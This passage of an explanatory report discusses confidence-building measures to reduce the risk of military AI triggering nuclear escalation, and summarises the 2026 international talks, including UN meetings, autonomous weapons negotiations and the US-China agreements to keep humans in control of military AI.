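A country does not need a rival's agreement to review its own systems, train its own officers or decide to wait before retaliating. It can also program its targeting software to avoid nuclear sites, which would make the rival less likely to fear for its arsenal. Hotlines and shared rules for autonomous vessels need cooperation, and a rival may not comply, but it would gain only a limited advantage by ignoring them.

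The need for secrecy is a harder problem. A government that explained how its warning software works might reassure its rival but could also reveal how to deceive the software. As a partial solution, Perry World House suggests that an agreement could refer to standards and testing methods without exposing classified programs, since some of these are already public because much military AI comes from commercial companies. A rival would then learn how carefully a country tests its software, but not what the software does.

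None of these measures settles the disputes over Taiwan, Kashmir, Korea or Ukraine, but that is not a good reason to reject them. Wan accepts that practical steps alone will not resolve the underlying tensions and still considers them urgent. Halving the chance that a leader acts on a false warning in a crisis reduces that danger as much as halving the number of crises would, and it may be easier. Better relations would still protect against more dangers, including mistakes nobody has thought of.

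### Where the talks stood in late 2026

Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty normally review it every five years. Their May 2026 conference ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. An agreed document would not have committed India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan to anything, because they were outside the treaty.

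Talks on AI did slightly better. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that UN members held their first meeting on military AI under UN auspices in June. Geiss's institute opened a centre on AI and security that summer, with funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. But *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that November's negotiations on autonomous weapons produced only a commitment, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop regulations by 2028.

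The most active talks were between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, which their governments had not held since May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Both measures address AI as an enabler, because they could help the governments identify an accident before either responds to it. But a new line may work no better than the existing ones, which China has sometimes left unanswered.

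Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This goes further than the 2024 understanding because it appears to include conventional operations. However, it limits only what AI may do alone and still allows AI to advise the people who act. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

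On 4 December, a UN conference of the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted it, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).
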